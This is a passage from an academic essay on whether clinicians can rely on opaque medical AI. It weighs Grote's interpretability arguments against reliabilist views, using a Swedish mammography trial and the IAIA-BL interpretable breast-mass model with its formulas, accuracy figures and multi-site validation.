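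They also accept that a system's reliability depends on where it is used. Their example is Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Grote's first objection therefore has little force against their version.

### From the average to the single patient

Grote also objects that good performance overall may not establish that a model is reliable in an individual case. The Indian figures illustrate the gap. The probability that a patient flagged by a test really has the disease depends on how common the disease is:

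P(ill | flagged) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In Brant and colleagues' sample, 3.7% of the gradable images showed severe or proliferative disease. With a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%, the formula gives about 51% as the share of flagged patients who had disease that advanced. In a clinic where the prevalence was 10%, about 75% of the patients flagged by the same system would have it. A doctor who knows these numbers can judge how seriously to take a flag in general, but she still doesn't know whether a particular flag is a false alarm.

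Grote himself compares this to the problem of choosing a treatment for one patient from the average effect in a trial. Drugs and models therefore share this difficulty, so it can't support his claim that they differ. Doctors partly address it by looking at results for narrower groups, and auditors of models can do the same, as the figures for patients over 60 show.

His remaining objection is that London's account leaves the clinician little to do except defer. Mangalam and Kiyono describe a patient who looks stable but has a 73% probability of sepsis within six hours, according to a model. The model may have detected an early pattern in the patient's vital signs, or it may be responding to a medication list that happens to resemble those of septic patients. The doctor would want to know which before deciding whether to override the model.

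Durán and Jongsma also reject blind deference. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a reliable system without yet being justified in acting on its output. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Knowing the risk isn't enough to settle which is right, so the doctor still has a real role in choosing what to do. But the distinction between believing and acting doesn't help her much with the sepsis alert, where she has to decide whether to believe the prediction.

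### A randomised trial in Sweden

The strongest recent evidence for the reliabilist comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the kind London asks for. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the standard reading by two radiologists. In the first group, the AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped with detection.

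The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that AI support was not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

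The trial also weakens Grote's complaint that London ignores how clinicians and models work together. Gommers and colleagues tested radiologists using the AI, so if the radiologists had deferred to bad advice too often, the results would have shown the harm. Grote praises London for insisting on clinical end points, and cites his 2021 work with Konstantin Genin on why better diagnostic accuracy may not make patients healthier. The rate of interval cancers is closer to what matters to patients than a score on stored images, although it doesn't measure deaths.

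It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Sweden. Swedish women are usually invited every one and a half to two years, and the trial compared the AI with standard reading by two radiologists. The comparison would be different in a country with longer gaps between screenings or only one reader per mammogram. The trial gives Swedish clinics a good reason to use the system without waiting for an explanation, but it doesn't show whether a more transparent one would have done better, because it had no group in which radiologists used an interpretable model. London's standard allows for that possibility. An interpretable model that was less accurate on its own might still lead to better outcomes if doctors could catch more of its mistakes, and this could be tested in a trial.

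### What patients need to know

Opaque models might also stop patients from taking part in decisions about their treatment. Patients differ in what they value, and some would accept a shorter life if it meant less suffering. A system that recommends whatever prolongs life most could bring back paternalistic medicine, in which the patient has no say.

Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem in this case is the lack of choice, which a fully transparent system could also cause. They suggest that the system rank several suitable treatments, and that the doctor or the system add information about risks and side effects. The doctor then has to be able to explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, but doesn't have to explain the algorithm.

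Grote takes the other side of the debate but reaches a similar conclusion. He would give patients only general information about the model, and he rejects the idea, for which he cites Watson and colleagues (2019), that personalised explanations of a model's output serve patients best.

Grote doesn't specify what the general information should include. If it is mainly about how well the model works and for whom, a reliabilist can supply all of it, and his disagreement with London is about what the clinician needs. His worry about overburdening patients also seems weaker than he suggests, since a doctor could put an individual explanation into plain words, just as she could a general one. If a patient suspects that a prediction rests on an error in her record, an individual explanation that is faithful to the model could help her find it, while general performance figures would not.

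Practical information was probably more useful to the Thai patients. Beede told MIT Technology Review that they didn't much mind whether a human or an AI read their images, and cared more about what the experience would be like. A consent form could have stated that the result might come within minutes, but that about one photograph in five would produce no result and might mean a trip to another clinic.

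## A mammography model built to show its reasons

London objects to a blanket preference for interpretable models because he expects them to be less accurate. Rudin thinks this loss of accuracy is largely a myth. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports her view that simple models can perform about as well as deep networks if the data are carefully prepared, particularly when the variables mean something on their own, as age and blood pressure do. Interpretability can even improve accuracy, because developers who understand a model's results can process the data better for the next version. She would allow black boxes in high-stakes decisions only if someone had shown that no interpretable model was as accurate.

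One of her examples from criminal justice involves COMPAS, a complex commercial model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Grote and Buchholz describe in *Shaking up the dogma* how she matched its accuracy with three rules about age and past crimes. They point out that her claim applies only to data of this kind, not to mammograms.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Grote takes the problem seriously because the first models to match medical experts at diagnosing from images were all deep networks. He gives several reasons why the gap between interpretable and black-box models may be smaller than it looks. One, which he takes from Rudin, is that developers can narrow it by choosing the right variables and collecting better data. But better data would usually help a black box too, so it narrows the gap only if the interpretable model gains more.

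He also distinguishes between discovering which patterns predict a disease and using them. Developers may need a huge model for discovery, but can often remove some of the complexity afterwards. In distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a small neural network learns to reproduce the outputs of several large ones. The smaller network is still a black box, though, and may be just as hard to interpret.

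BagNets, by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, fit Grote's purpose better. A BagNet extracts features from small patches of an image and combines them with a linear classifier, so people can see how much each patch contributed. A heatmap of these contributions is faithful to the model, unlike some saliency maps. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, BagNets came close to the best deep networks. The step from a patch's pixels to its features is still opaque.

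Grote also suspects that the best benchmark scores are inflated. He cites a review by Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina that found that the top 10% of medical imaging models on one benchmark gave noisy results on another. An interpretable model might score lower and still do better in hospitals, because its constraints stop it from fitting the quirks of the benchmark data. This is his most important argument for generalizability, and researchers have since tested it on his main example.

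Grote concedes that his case is empirical and that new black boxes could refute it. If a performance gap remains, the choice may depend on values. He would rather have a model that people understand reasonably well and that is stable across settings than one that does "miraculously well" in some conditions and fails badly in others. Few people would disagree, but the choice is much harder if the interpretable model is less accurate and no more stable.

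His later paper with Buchholz narrows the remark about values. Grote and Buchholz define a trade-off as a hard choice between two aims that nobody can fully achieve together, and they look for cases where part of this definition fails. Sometimes a model can be both accurate and interpretable, like Rudin's three rules, or one aim clearly matters more. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, for example, are useful even though nobody fully understands how proteins fold. In such cases, developers can choose a model without appealing to moral values. Grote and Buchholz also know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability have to conflict.

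This is consistent with what Grote wrote in 2023, because he brought in values only for cases where interpretable models fall short. But Grote and Buchholz count his mammography example among the cases that need no moral judgement, because the model's accuracy comes close to the state of the art. I think it still needs one, because if an interpretable model misses even a few more cancers, someone has to decide how many missed cancers its interpretability is worth.

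Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate model could sometimes be better even for patients' health, since a prediction helps only if a clinician uses it well. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people, especially experts, keep rejecting an algorithm's advice after seeing it perform well. People do this more often when they find the algorithm opaque. So a hospital might benefit more from a slightly less accurate model that its doctors are willing to use. They suggest that always putting accuracy first could itself be a "lethal prejudice", a phrase they take from London and use against him.

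This shows what could happen but not how often. In the Swedish mammography trial, any aversion was too weak to cancel the benefit of AI support. Patients may not share the doctors' preference. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which participants were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

### From image patches to a probability

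Grote's main example is a model for classifying breast masses that Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, developed at Duke University (*IAIA-BL*, 2021). The model is based on how radiologists describe the edge, or margin, of a mass. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has thin spikes, which are often a sign of invasive cancer. The model scores a mass for each type of margin and uses only these three scores to estimate the probability of cancer.

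The researchers collected 1,136 images from 484 patients. They excluded 579 masses with obscured margins, which are a poor guide to whether a mass is malignant, and 41 masses of a rare type, leaving 516 images. A radiologist labelled the margins, and on 30 images also marked exactly which parts showed the margin type.

The model can't find a mass by itself, so a radiologist first has to mark the region. A deep network then turns the cropped image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches and describes each patch with 512 numbers. The model compares every patch with 11 prototypes, each taken from a training image. Four of them represent circumscribed margins, three indistinct and four spiculated. If d is the squared distance between a patch's numbers and a prototype's, then

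similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. The similarity is high for a near-perfect match and close to zero for patches that are far apart. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest similarities, and weighted sums of these averages give the three margin scores. The radiologist can see which parts of the mass matched, next to the training images they matched.

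The last step is a short formula:

cancer score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

P(cancer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cancer score − 155) / 100))

Suppose a mass has margin scores of −10 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and 20 for spiculated (invented numbers). Its cancer score is 160 + 50 + 120 = 330, which gives a probability of about 85%. A mass with margin scores of 10, 0 and −5 has a cancer score of −190 and a probability of about 3%. Doctors recommend a biopsy for anything above 2%, so they would recommend one for both patients. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that even the difference between 5% and 95% would not change the decision. They conclude that a probability alone is of little use and that radiologists need to see the reasons for it.

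Even this formula is easy to misread. The weight for indistinct margins is negative, and Barnett and colleagues write that a high indistinct score points to a benign mass. But Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, write that indistinct margins moderately raise the probability of cancer. Both can be right, because raising the indistinct score alone lowers the cancer score, but moving one point from the circumscribed score to the indistinct score raises the cancer score by six.

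Using prototypes did not prevent shortcut learning. The researchers first trained an older prototype model, ProtoPNet, on the mammograms. It did well in validation, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue, which the researchers could see because prototypes are pieces of real images. They then changed the training to penalise matches outside the areas the radiologist had marked. The validation score had not revealed the fault, which supports Grote's view that transparency helps developers evaluate a model.

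### How accurate is it?

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with VGG-16, a standard deep network, and with radiologists. The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Interpretable model | VGG-16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignancy (75 test images) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |
| Margin type (78 test images) | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | not reported |

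The radiologists had more information than the model, but they worked on consumer-grade monitors and don't normally estimate probabilities, so their figure is only a rough standard.

Grote writes that it is unclear how the model compares with unconstrained deep networks. Yet the preprint contains such a comparison. The abstract of the journal version, *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), reports that the model classifies lesion margins no less accurately than a black box trained on the same data.

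His doubt is still partly justified. With so few images, VGG-16 could be much better than the interpretable model at recognising cancer, or somewhat worse. The test images came from only 49 patients, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty. VGG-16 was also trained on just a few hundred mammograms, far fewer than were used for the systems that rival radiologists. The margin comparison favoured the black box in one respect, because the researchers chose the version of VGG-16 that did best on the test images.

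They also measured each model's activation precision, the share of its most strongly highlighted 5% of pixels that lie inside an area marked by a radiologist. For the mass as a whole, it was 0.94 for the interpretable model and 0.45 for VGG-16 with Grad-CAM. For the exact part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant, the figures were 0.41 and 0.21, so more than half of the interpretable model's most strongly highlighted pixels were outside that part. The comparison also somewhat favours the interpretable model, because only its training penalised matches outside the marked areas.

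### The same model at other hospitals

Moffett and colleagues tested the finished model on 103 images from Emory University and 425 from iCAD, a company that sells software for reading mammograms. Its AUROC for margins was 0.95 at Duke but 0.63 at Emory, where the confidence interval extended down to 0.51, barely above chance. On the iCAD images, which were labelled only as spiculated or not, it was 0.70. VGG-16 did about as badly, with 0.68 at Emory and 0.72 on the iCAD images. The researchers had corrected a bug in the original VGG-16 baseline, and they report the corrected version's AUROC at Duke as 0.92 in the text but 0.95 in the table. Across the models, the AUROC for malignancy fell by an average of 0.12, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

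This result counts against the idea that constraints make a model more stable. The interpretable model's activations were still centered on the mass, with an activation precision of 1.00 at Emory and 0.92 on the iCAD images, but it classified margins no better than the black box. Shortcuts in the surrounding tissue are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the drop. Moffett and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift and the small size of mammography data sets.

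Differences in labelling may have contributed. The model learned from one radiologist's labels, and radiologists often disagree about margins. In studies that Barnett and colleagues cite, agreement between radiologists ranged from 0.48 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If radiologists at Emory drew the line between circumscribed and indistinct margins differently, the model would have lost points for classifying margins as the Duke radiologist did.

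Moffett and colleagues conclude that interpretability can generalize even when performance does not. But activation precision measures only whether the matches lie in the right area, not whether the matched patches look alike. A radiologist at Emory who checked only the location of the matches would have had no warning that the model was performing close to chance.

### Built in or added afterwards?

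Grote worries that the line between built-in and post hoc explanations is blurry. He asks whether it matters for faithfulness if a map is part of a network's last layers or sits on top of them. It matters in this model because the prediction is calculated from the similarities, so changing a similarity changes the prediction. With VGG-16, deleting the Grad-CAM map would leave the output unchanged.

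However, the model still computes similarity from numbers that a deep network produces, and nobody knows what most of them stand for. It could rate two patches as similar because of their contrast or grain, which a radiologist might consider irrelevant. The explanation shows that one margin resembles another, but not in what respect. Prototypes therefore improve on a heatmap only if the clinician can see the resemblance too. Researchers could test this by hiding the model's scores and asking radiologists which prototype a new margin looks most like.

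The highlighted area is also less precise than it seems. Each layer of the network mixes information from neighbouring patches, so the numbers for one patch depend on a wider area than the map highlights. Barnett and colleagues' guarantee that the explanation matches the model's reasoning holds only for the steps after the network has computed the similarities.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to catch a mistake. The model classified a spiculated mass as circumscribed because it matched the top edge, which really was circumscribed, and missed the spikes at the bottom. The highlighted area therefore looked right. A radiologist would have to notice the spikes herself, but she could then see from the explanation that the model had missed them and that she had good reason to overrule it.

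### Do readers benefit?

A 2023 conference paper from SPIE, a society for optics and photonics, describes a user interface that shows the model's predicted margin, its confidence and the two closest prototypes. In preliminary results, readers became more accurate and more confident about both margins and malignancy.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the prototypes caused the improvement, since a prediction alone also helped in the experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues.

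The increase in confidence could also be a problem. Grote and Buchholz discuss a 2024 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which people using interpretable models trusted the predictions too much, even when the predictions were obviously wrong. In an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants could follow a simple model's predictions more easily but didn't make better decisions.

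Grote and Buchholz are cautious about applying such results to hospitals because the participants are usually students or online workers with little at stake, and they may do better once they get used to a model. But the two philosophers accept that if several meta-analyses of realistic studies found no benefit from interpretability, there would be no reason to give up accuracy for it.

### Diseases with poorly understood signs

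Grote doubts that the approach will work as well where medical knowledge is less advanced. Radiologists already had standard terms for margins, so they could label the images and recognise a bad prototype. Predicting how a disease will progress is harder because it often requires combining several kinds of data, and developers may be unable to tell a useful new sign from a shortcut.

The same difficulty already arises in mammography. Barnett and colleagues suspect that VGG-16 inferred patients' ages from the density of healthy breast tissue, which they treat as confounding information. Yet they also suggest that adding age to their own model might improve it, because age helps predict cancer. They apparently object to the hidden way VGG-16 may have obtained the information. Openly adding familiar signs doesn't always help, though. Another paper from SPIE describes a version that also scored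 the shape of the mass but predicted malignancy no better.
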